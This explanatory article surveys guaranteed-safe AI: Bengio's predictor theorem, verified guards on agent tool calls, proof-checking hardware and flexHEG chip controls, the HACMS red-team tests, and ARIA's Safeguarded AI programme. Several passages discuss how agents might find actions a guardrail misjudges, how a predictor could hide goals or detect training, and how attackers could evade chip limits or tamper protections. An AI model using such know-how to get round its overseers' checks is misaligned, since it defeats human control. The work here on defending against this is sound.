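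Nobody has such a limit on a large network's error, even if the error shrinks as training continues. A small average error would not be enough, because an agent that searches for actions the guardrail accepts may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. Until someone solves it, a neural guardrail can estimate the risk but cannot give a sound bound on it.

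### Could the predictor have goals of its own?

A predictor might also answer most questions honestly but underestimate harm whenever this served a hidden goal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce such a system. The method compares the predictor's probabilities with a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. An electricity forecaster trained this way would not be rewarded for forecasts that push demand towards the predicted value.

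Their main theorem groups possible predictors into bands with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that a limit C exists. The case for safety therefore depends on C and R being small. The paper gives informal arguments that they are, but acknowledges that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

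The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the predictor has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is much less reassuring without it. One misconception, such as the idea that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one in 1,000 predictors in some band had this misconception, R would be at least one in 1,000.

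The predictor would also act as a guardrail for its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a particular procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives this a 55% chance. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The formal version compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. Suppose the system withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds. It would withhold one that raised the risk from 1% to 3%, but release one that raised it from 20% to 30%, although the second adds five times as much risk. Developers would probably also want an absolute limit. Small effects could also build up. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, together they would multiply them by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore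 treat a limit on the total as a separate condition that developers have to establish.

The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Some critics doubt that prediction and action can be separated so easily. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an AI that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. LawZero accepts that this can happen. Its design puts the choice of action in separate code that people can inspect, which makes the goal visible but doesn't ensure that it is safe.

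Bengio believes newer research can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. Critics reply that this may come too late to matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a subject of current research. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

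Another LawZero study, summarised on the organisation's research page, bears on whether a predictor could behave differently during training. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on one sentence, and the models could easily detect which sentence it was. One disturbance simulated dropout, a technique developers have used in training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained.

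### Verified rules for tool calls

Engineers who restrict only an agent's actions can avoid most questions about beliefs. Suppose an airline's policy allows refunds only to the original method of payment. A small program between the agent and the booking system checks every refund against the rule refund_target = payment_source and blocks any that violates it, whatever the customer has persuaded the agent to believe.

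Like the rule that a tank's pump stays off above 80 litres, this property needs no world model but covers only the command.

The written policy still has to be turned into formal rules. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes these rules as a formal specification, then writes a program that checks the agent's actions, with a proof in Lean that the program matches the specification. People have to check that the specification matches the policy and that its rules don't conflict. Policies such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" are hard to formalise. The language model also extracts some of the facts the program needs, such as the original method of payment, from the record of the task. If it extracts the wrong payment method, the program can approve the wrong refund even when its rules are correct.

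*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) checks the translation from instructions to formal rules in two ways. Ordinary software looks for errors, contradictions and empty rules, while a second language model judges whether the rules keep the original meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the text and the formal rules must permit the same actions in every situation the system can reach. It criticises existing methods for typically relying on a language model's translation without validating it.

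Even simple checks find many faults. *NOMOS* (2026) compares each draft rule with the published description of the tool it controls. This check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Some faulty rules referred to information that the tool doesn't accept, so they would have blocked the tool permanently. But the check doesn't compare the rules with the written policy, so a rule can pass and still misstate it.

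*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by proving in Lean that its guard's decisions agree with a separate definition of what the rules mean, including rules about the order of events. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, small language models made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when they ran without the guard, and none when they ran with it.

Given the proof, we would expect the score of zero. The effect on the agents' work is more informative, because a guard that blocked every call would also score zero. The agents' success rate did not change significantly when the guard returned explanations for its refusals so that the agents could correct their calls. The system can also search for a similar call that the policy permits and supply that call along with a proof.

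Other rules have interfered much more with legitimate tasks. In one set of tasks involving the messaging service Slack, *NOMOS* repaired a single rule. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 attempts to none, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Verification guarantees that the system enforces a rule, even if the rule is too broad and blocks legitimate actions.

These rules do not cover what an agent tells people. The airline's agent could still promise a refund that it can't make. Some tools also have effects that a simple rule can't describe. A rule can limit who receives an agent's emails, but judging whether an email misleads its reader raises the original problem of harmful advice again. The method works best for tools with narrow, well-defined effects, such as issuing refunds, and worst for tools that send free text or run arbitrary programs.

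### One verified task at a time

A general agent might still receive a separate guarantee for each task. It could schedule reserve power stations on Monday under one world model and specification, and handle refunds on Tuesday under another. Each approval would expire at the end of its time horizon. Safety is easier to specify for a fixed task. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to require fewer resources over time, because engineers can reuse specifications and methods for new AI systems.

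A person or program would have to decide which specification applies to each request. If a language model did this, it might mistake a risky request for a harmless one and apply rules that are too weak. The system would therefore need to refuse any request it can't confidently match to an approved task.

Tasks that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose a company has £10,000 in its account and must keep at least £1,000. One task pays suppliers and another buys equipment, and each has approval to spend up to £9,000. Either is safe alone, but together they could overdraw the account. Engineers can prevent this by giving each task a fixed share of the money, just as the proof for two connected water tanks limited the flow between them. This works only for resources the engineers have thought to include. Small risks also add up across tasks, as they do when operators renew a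 controller's approval every day.

The largest loss from requiring safety guarantees is generality. People want a general assistant partly for requests that nobody anticipated, such as advice on a family dispute or a new research question, and these are the tasks least likely to have an adequate world model. For these, developers would have to choose between having the assistant refuse and letting it give an answer whose risk they can only estimate.

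## Provable contracts and proof-checking hardware

Every guarantee so far relies on someone choosing to run the verifier and accept its result. A developer in a hurry or someone who stole the AI system could skip the check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes removing that choice by building machines that can't act until they have checked that a proof is valid.

A provably compliant system is a machine, program, organisation or combination of these that provably meets a formal specification. Provably compliant hardware is the physical kind, such as a lock that opens only for the right key, or an AI chip that runs only proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof of its own compliance.

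A provable contract is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. The idea generalises smart contracts, which are programs that move cryptocurrency automatically when certain conditions hold. Enforcing a provable contract does not require a lawsuit, because the machine does not work unless the conditions hold.

### One order at a DNA synthesiser

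In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. Provable contracts would block them at several points, including the chips that run the AI and the machine that makes the DNA.

Under Omohundro's simpler proposal, a biosafety board decides what such machines may make. Suppose the board approves a harmless protein with 50 building blocks. Three DNA letters encode each block, and each block has about three possible spellings on average, so roughly 3⁵⁰, or 7 × 10²³, different sequences produce the same protein. The board can't sign them all, so it signs the protein, and the laboratory's AI system picks the spelling that works best in the laboratory's cells.

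1. The AI system asks the synthesiser for a particular sequence of 150 letters.
2. It attaches the board's digital signature for the protein and a proof that the sequence spells that protein. Producing the signature requires the board's secret key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
3. The synthesiser's processor checks the signature, the expiry date of the approval and every step of the proof.
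4. If everything passes, the machine makes that sequence. Otherwise it makes nothing, and the AI system can try again with a better proof.
5. If somebody opens the case, sensors detect it and the processor erases its secret keys. Without them, it can't decrypt the program that runs the machine.

This proof is so simple that the synthesiser could do the translation itself. Attaching a proof matters more for harder rules, such as a rule about everything a program might do.

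The specification would also have to cover the other ways of reading the sequence, because the same DNA codes for a different protein if a cell starts reading at the second letter.

### From sensors and processors to whole systems

The order is safe only if the processor follows its instructions, the clock is correct and the pumps deliver the right letters. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for every layer of a system. One proof would show that the processor executes instructions correctly. A second would assume this and show that the operating system starts only proof-carrying programs. A third would assume both and show that the control program sends the pumps only approved orders. The proof for two connected water tanks was built up in the same way.

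Sensors are a weak point in this chain. A proof can show that a program responds correctly to a reading, but not that the reading is true. For example, an attacker can feed a recording to a camera. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors and list provably valid sensors among the problems still to solve. They put provable meta-contracts at the top of the hierarchy. These control how people create and change other contracts, for example by a vote.

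The hardware matters because a physical effect can defeat software even when engineers have verified it correctly. Most computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells, which can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there.

Suppose a verified program stores a 0 for "not approved" and provably writes a 1 only after checking a valid signature. Another program on the same machine repeatedly accesses ("hammers") the neighbouring row of memory, and the 0 becomes a 1. The proof is valid, but it rests on the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

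Omohundro writes in *Regulating AGI* that some Nvidia AI chips are vulnerable too. He proposes that AI systems write code that provably never reads memory in a dangerous pattern. This would work only if every program on the machine, including the attacker's, had to carry such a proof. Engineers would also have to know which patterns are dangerous. That depends on the physics of the memory chip, so the proof again needs an accurate world model, this time of a memory cell.

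A flaw can also enter during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. Verifying the chip's intended design would not reveal the added capacitor, so Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the factories and designing chips so that inspectors can detect such changes.

### Erasing the keys

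*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a device could detect tampering. A fine conducting mesh runs through the walls of its enclosure, and drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps them running if somebody cuts the power.

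Erasing the keys protects the device only if the sensors detect every kind of intrusion and the erasure finishes before the attacker can read anything. The machine must also be useless without its keys, which is doubtful for a DNA synthesiser because a thief could remove the processor and connect another computer to the pumps. An AI chip might also keep working if the thief obtained a copy of its startup software, which a single rogue employee could leak. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider destroying the chip, for example with a voltage surge or a small amount of material that burns very hot.

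Either response creates a new danger. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker who only wants to disable the machines could trigger the tamper response deliberately.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Later work focused on AI chips. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure nobody can break them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report they wrote with Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, who came up with the original concept.

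The design has two main components. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can inspect, encrypt and block data. A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an outside team to add a guarantee processor, because chips in different servers exchange data through it during a large training run.

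Such a device could require a valid licence, limit where a chip operates, or encrypt a model so that only approved chips can run it. It could also limit the computation used to train a model, which is a rough measure of the model's capabilities.

Adding up this computation across chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, although the two chips together performed only 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data and sends the whole list with any result. When it receives a list, it updates a chip's count only if the new figure is higher. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

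A developer might try to evade the limit by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as "new data". The guarantee processor could block large amounts of data unless an auditor had inspected it or someone had registered it months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs and would have to wait more than two years.

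In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules without reporting to any authority. The definition in *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) requires that owners can trust the device not to violate their confidentiality. But Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of this vision infeasible for early versions. Many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to check, and people would want to inspect the enclosures before trusting them.

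They therefore also describe devices that only verify claims. A chip might sign the statement "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train", and its owner would decide whether to share it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that developers could also prove, without exposing sensitive information, that a model had passed a safety evaluation.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for between $10 million and $100 million. Designing the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. Deployment could follow within two to four years if the components fit existing machines. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI. The prototype they mention measures a chip's power use in detail, which provides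 evidence of what the chip is doing. A full device would also need a secure enclosure and a way to stop the chip.

### What an attacker could still do

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a powerful AI system may find that sequence. This is correct for a mathematical description of the computer. But the shortest proof that a computer is safe may be too long for anyone to find or check, and an attacker can do things that the description leaves out.

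Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, though nobody outside government seems to know what this would cost per device. Other attacks leave the enclosure intact. The time a chip takes to do a calculation, or the power it uses, can reveal its secret key. Briefly disturbing the voltage while a chip checks a signature can make it accept a false one.

How much this matters depends on how many devices an attacker needs. Suppose a company has to tamper with 10% of the chips in a data centre to hide a forbidden training run. If tampering leaves visible marks, an inspector who examines 50 chips at random has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. But a single altered DNA synthesiser in a hidden laboratory could be enough to make a pathogen. The approach therefore gives weaker protection against misuse of DNA synthesisers, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's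 own example, than against large training runs.

Chips without the mechanism will also remain in use for years. Petrie and colleagues accept that the system could control only AI that needs the most computation, and Omohundro points out that people can run and modify small models on consumer hardware. Developers might divide a large system into parts that each stay below the limit.

Even a perfect device could check only the computation. If an AI system searches a program for security flaws, the chip cannot determine whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that hardware could one day enforce something like Asimov's laws of robotics, but this would require both a formal definition of harm and a world model.

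### Who controls the machines

Whoever writes the rules for such chips could gain great power over everyone who uses them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that the issuer could shut down AI systems by withholding the tokens. That would be useful in an emergency, but a government could also use this power against political opponents, and anyone who stole the issuer's key could license anything.

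Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from several parties. If a licence needs k of n possible signatures, any n − k + 1 parties can block it by refusing to sign. With five states and a requirement of four signatures, any two states could shut down every chip that needs a licence. If one signature were enough, a shutdown would require all five to refuse, but any one of them could license a dangerous training run. A rule that protects owners from a shutdown also makes it harder to stop a reckless state.

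Permanent rules could allow small or approved uses whatever the licensing authorities decided. But if those rules contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation. Devices that only verify claims would not give anyone an off switch, although a government could still compel owners to share the results.

### Location limits and expiry dates

A few modest uses are more plausible because they depend on simple facts that a chip can check. One is restricting where the chip can be located. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

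In a comment on the LessWrong post *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro calls mathematical proof and the laws of physics the only two absolute guarantees we have. The location check uses both, but it works only if the secret key is inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a small computer near the landmark and take the chip anywhere, though this would be much harder to do for thousands of chips than for one.

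CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing American export controls, which large-scale smuggling undermines. In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips by inspections, company statements or location signals. The American chip industry's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could implement the requirements.

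Expiry dates need only a reliable clock and a signed licence. Petrie and colleagues consider them the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner can block a shutdown message but can't forge a renewal. Owners could also bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove this to others, without giving any outside authority control.

An expiry date would also suit a guarantee that holds only for a limited time. Secure hardware could make sure that the grid controller stops after its 24 hours and hands over to the backup.

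## First applications and the research programme

The easiest first applications for guaranteed-safe AI are in software, because a program's surroundings are much simpler to describe than a city or a human body. The table below sorts some proposed applications from easiest to hardest. The first entry comes from the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and most of the others from Dalrymple's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme.

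| Task | What the world model describes | What the specification could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an old program from C into Rust | The inputs the program can receive | The new program does what the old one did | Users may rely on the old program's mistakes |
| Replace the core of an operating system | The processor and the attacker's powers | No program can read or change another's data without permission | Writing down everything the software should do |
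| Balance a power grid | Power stations, lines, weather and demand | The probability of a blackout stays below a limit | An enormous number of possible states |
| Allocate radio channels in a mobile network | Signals, moving phones and demand | At most one call in 10,000 drops | Conditions change within milliseconds |
| Drive a car | The car, its sensors and everyone nearby | The car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | Other people's behaviour |
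| Control an insulin pump | The patient's body | Blood sugar stays within a safe range | Patients differ, and biologists don't fully understand the body |
| Advise on climate policy | The atmosphere, oceans and economies | People disagree about this | Nobody can predict economies decades ahead |

Dalrymple's thesis lists what makes a good early application. Scientists should already understand the system, so that the difficulty lies mainly in the number of interacting components. Small differences in the starting conditions should not make the prediction unreliable. The problem should also come in a range of sizes, from trivial to beyond current methods, and engineers should have an existing controller for comparison. A power grid fits these criteria well. Weather prediction is on the thesis's list of candidates but is too chaotic to meet the criteria well.

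### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

The strongest results so far are in software. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Xavier Leroy wrote the CompCert compiler and proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the world model is a formal description of the C language and the processor. The specification requires the compiled program to match the behaviour defined by the original code, and Coq is the verifier.

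*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. The computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The only ones in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six processor-years looking for errors in the verified part and found none, although they found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's code ran about 12% slower than code from a standard compiler at a common setting.

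A second project verified seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that needs full control of the computer. The microkernel can divide the computer into partitions so that a program in one partition cannot interfere with the others. The team proved that about 10,000 lines of C code meet their specification, with a proof of about 480,000 lines. These two projects helped convince the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to try formal verification on whole vehicles.

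### HACMS: attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers would know the design and all the source code but have no physical access to the vehicle.

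Before the engineers changed anything, DARPA gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles. They found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it reject its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a restricted programming language that rules out many common errors. They used other tools to check how the components fit together, with assumptions and guarantees like those for the two connected water tanks. They proved three properties:

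- The software never uses memory in the unsafe ways that many attacks exploit.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

The third property doesn't protect against jamming, which stops messages from arriving at all. After 16 months of work, the red team had another six weeks to break in and could not.

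In the next, harder test, the engineers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and ran an unverified camera application in a separate partition. They gave the red team full control of that partition. Fisher and colleagues report that the red team could destroy the camera application but could not get out of its partition or disrupt the flight, on either the quadcopter or the helicopter. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that the red team repeated the attack while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

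In the last phase, the engineers added a verified program that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded the software or it came installed on a camera.

DARPA says that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. The two accounts are compatible if the remaining flaws did not let the hackers take control. Draper also notes that the programme treated some flaws as outside its scope.

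HACMS is good evidence that proofs can protect real machines from skilled attackers, and that engineers can secure a system without verifying all of it. It is much weaker evidence for guaranteed-safe AI as a whole. The proofs covered software, so they did not show that the helicopter would fly safely in bad weather. They also gave no bound on the probability of an accident, and no learned controller was flying the vehicle.

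### Does verification get cheaper with reuse?

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and another 11 to prove correct. The seL4 team spent a further nine person-years on better tools and methods for the proof. Verification therefore took ten times as much work as the program itself, and few companies would pay for that.

But other projects can reuse the result. If ten projects shared the 20 person-years of proofs and tools, each one's share would be two person-years, plus the work on its own additions. HACMS, for example, used seL4 in both of its aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar savings in effort for guaranteed-safe AI.

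How much work engineers save by reusing a component depends on the component. A microkernel does much the same job in a helicopter as in a power station, so its proof transfers almost unchanged. A world model of Britain's grid would transfer only partly to France, because the physics of power lines is the same but the power stations, the demand and the risk people accept differ. Someone would also have to check that the old assumptions hold in the new setting. Any mistake in a shared model can affect every system that uses it.

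Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* quotes the argument that formal methods need more work at the start but also save work later by practically eliminating debugging, which takes up much of a normal software project. The errors in CompCert suggest that this is too optimistic, because programmers still have to debug whatever the proof leaves out. Even so, the saving could be large for software that many people use for a long time.

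### The doubts that Safeguarded AI set out to refute

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave the Safeguarded AI programme £59 million to extend these methods to physical systems controlled by advanced AI. Work began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple's thesis for the programme divided the work into three areas, each with a demonstration meant to address a particular doubt.

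| Area | Doubt | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, and a checker for AI-written proofs |
| Machine learning | Even with a specification, AI that provably meets it would not be competitive | A learned controller for an important system, tested in simulation, that has a verified bound on risk and outperforms controllers without one |
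| Applications | Even if such AI existed, companies would use ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps a verified system in everyday use |

The order matters because resolving one doubt would leave the next one open. Even with a perfect modelling tool, the programme would still have to show that a verified controller can compete, and then that a grid operator would buy a controller that had excelled only in simulation.

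The tooling would be public, partly so that rival organisations could check certificates from each other's AI systems. The machine-learning work would take place in a single secure organisation. Dalrymple expected methods for making AI follow any specification to also help people who wrote harmful ones, so these methods could not simply be published.

### When cooperation would pay

Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would persuade rivals to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the danger of catastrophe had passed. According to the thesis, such an agreement could become rational if this safe route took less than 15 years and provided more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way.

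The argument uses a game with two players, who can each follow the safe route or race ahead with mainstream AI. Winning the race without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. The safe route provides a share s of the full value for T years and all of it afterwards. The thesis discounts future value at 5.33% a year, which was the American central bank's interest rate at the time. The safe route is then worth

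v = s × (1 − d) + d, where d = 1/1.0533ᵀ.

With s at 6% and T at 13 years, d is 0.51 and v is 0.54.

The thesis assumes that mainstream AI leads to an accident half the time. If both players race, each wins half the time and avoids an accident half the time, so each can expect a payoff of about 0.25, plus a little for coming second. If only one races, that player almost certainly wins and can expect about 0.5.

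If we ignore accidents on the safe route, both players do better by cooperating than by racing once v is above about 0.26. But when v is between about 0.26 and 0.5, each player can still gain by breaking the agreement, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.5, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too, which makes the game a stag hunt.

| Expectation | Years | Share of value in the meantime | Value of the safe route | Result |
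|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Both prefer to race |
| At the thesis's limits | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Cheating still pays slightly |
| After a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Cooperation pays if the other cooperates |
| What Dalrymple thought success would make possible | 10 | 17% | 0.66 | Cooperation pays if the other cooperates |

In this model, the length of the safe route matters much more than the profits along the way. A 13-year route with no profits would still be worth 0.51, while a 20-year route would have to provide about 23% of the full value in the meantime to reach 0.5. Commercial demonstrations could still help by persuading people that the route would be short.

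The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think racing is. The thesis assumes a 50% risk of an accident because that is the least confident assumption between two outcomes, not because there is evidence for it. A developer who puts the risk at 10% would expect 0.9 from breaking the agreement, which is more than any route in the table offers. A more patient developer would keep the agreement at a lower risk. At a discount rate of 1%, the 10-year route is worth about 0.92, so any accident risk above about 8% would make breaking the agreement unattractive.

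Even in a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, they may race because neither trusts the other. The public tools for checking certificates were supposed to reduce this distrust, but a certificate for one system doesn't prove that its owner isn't hiding another.

### The machine-learning track is cancelled

ARIA funded several teams to prepare proposals for the machine-learning work, then invited bids for a single £18 million grant, due by 1 October 2025. It never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon gain many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that none of the bids would succeed,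 and ARIA's leaders agreed to stop the selection.

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, which would now also cover ordinary software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple suggested that the first demonstration be a verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. AI companies could also use the tools to train their models, since a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests.

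ARIA then cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical systems, although its programme page says that first-round teams could finish their projects. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. This plan relied partly on the possibility that developers would keep the riskiest AI off the open market, which ARIA now considered disproved.

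Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, then succeeded Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. In a May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which would let AI act only within verified specifications, has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by securing software that AI-assisted attackers might target. One advantage is that a verified firewall protects its owner even without an agreement between rivals.

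The reason for cancelling the grant was sound for proof-writing. Anthropic and Theorem's 2026 proofs for 123 software libraries show how quickly general-purpose models took over that work. But the grant would also have paid for methods of training easily verified controllers and their backups, which better proof-writing does not automatically provide. HASH, a company in the programme, wrote in May 2026 that using machine learning to build world models still matters and that it would continue this work itself.

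### A supply chain for medicines

HASH also leads SAILS, which ARIA's programme page uses as its example of an application team. SAILS studies how AI could make the supply of medicines cheaper and more reliable. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and looked for the most promising uses of verified AI.

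HASH has also developed Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, which suit this kind of problem. In a supply chain, the tokens could stand for batches of a vaccine and the places for a factory, a cold store and a hospital. A specification might limit the probability that a hospital runs out, or forbid the release of a batch before it has passed inspection. Verifying the inspection rule requires only a check on the order of events, but verifying the limit on shortages requires probabilities for delays, failed batches and sudden demand, which are much harder to justify.

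These results fit the purpose of the first round, which was for teams to find out what users need and draft models by hand. They do not include a verified controller or a measured improvement over existing planning software. HASH is working with industrial partners on pilots, but in May 2026 it still described probabilistic proofs of safety as a feature it was excited to add to its platform.

### Eight-week attacks on verified software

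The programme's new applications follow the example of HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive. In May 2026, ARIA called for cybersecurity proposals, offering £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one red team to attack it. It eventually chose eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

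The work proceeds in cycles of eight weeks:

1. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it has certain security properties.
2. The red team, which has been able to see all the work, spends a week trying to break it.
3. The team studies the attacks for a week and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

This schedule would have been unrealistic without AI. By the call's estimate, seL4 took about 27 person-years. A team of four can do less than half a person-year of work in a six-week cycle, so at the old pace it would need almost 60 cycles to verify seL4, and the programme has time for about eight. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which could be about half of the team's budget.

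The red team is necessary because a proof cannot reveal what the specification leaves out. It has one week, compared with six in HACMS, but the attackers now have AI as well. According to the call, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Software that withstands such attackers has passed a harder test than the HACMS helicopter did.

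ARIA argues that defenders have a natural advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", where an attacker can only send data to a computer. Engineers can describe everything such an attacker could do, and if they prove that no input makes the program break its specification, the attacker has no such flaw to exploit. The argument doesn't cover attackers who trick employees, tamper with deliveries or measure a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the several trillion pounds that cyberattacks cost each year, and that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion. Achieving that would require replacing most of the world's vulnerable software with verified software, which would take far longer than proving a few components secure.

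The first cycle was due to end in late October 2026. In November, ARIA's funding page gave no results from it, but ARIA was inviting further proposals there. Applicants to the second round were to hear back by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

### Which milestones survived

The tooling milestone is partly complete. People can build and combine models in CatColab, and ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, at least seven of which had closed by September 2026. But in May the common modelling language and the large-scale proof software were still unfinished. The programme has therefore not yet resolved the doubt about whether experts can specify safety in the real world, at least for systems as complicated as a power grid.

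The machine-learning milestone was a learned controller that has a verified bound on risk and outperforms unverified competitors. An AI system from outside the programme can now write many of the proofs, so frontier models have superseded part of the work, and ARIA dropped the rest. The controller would have been valuable whoever wrote the proof, because it would have shown how much performance must be given up for safety. The programme no longer has a team whose main task is to produce it.

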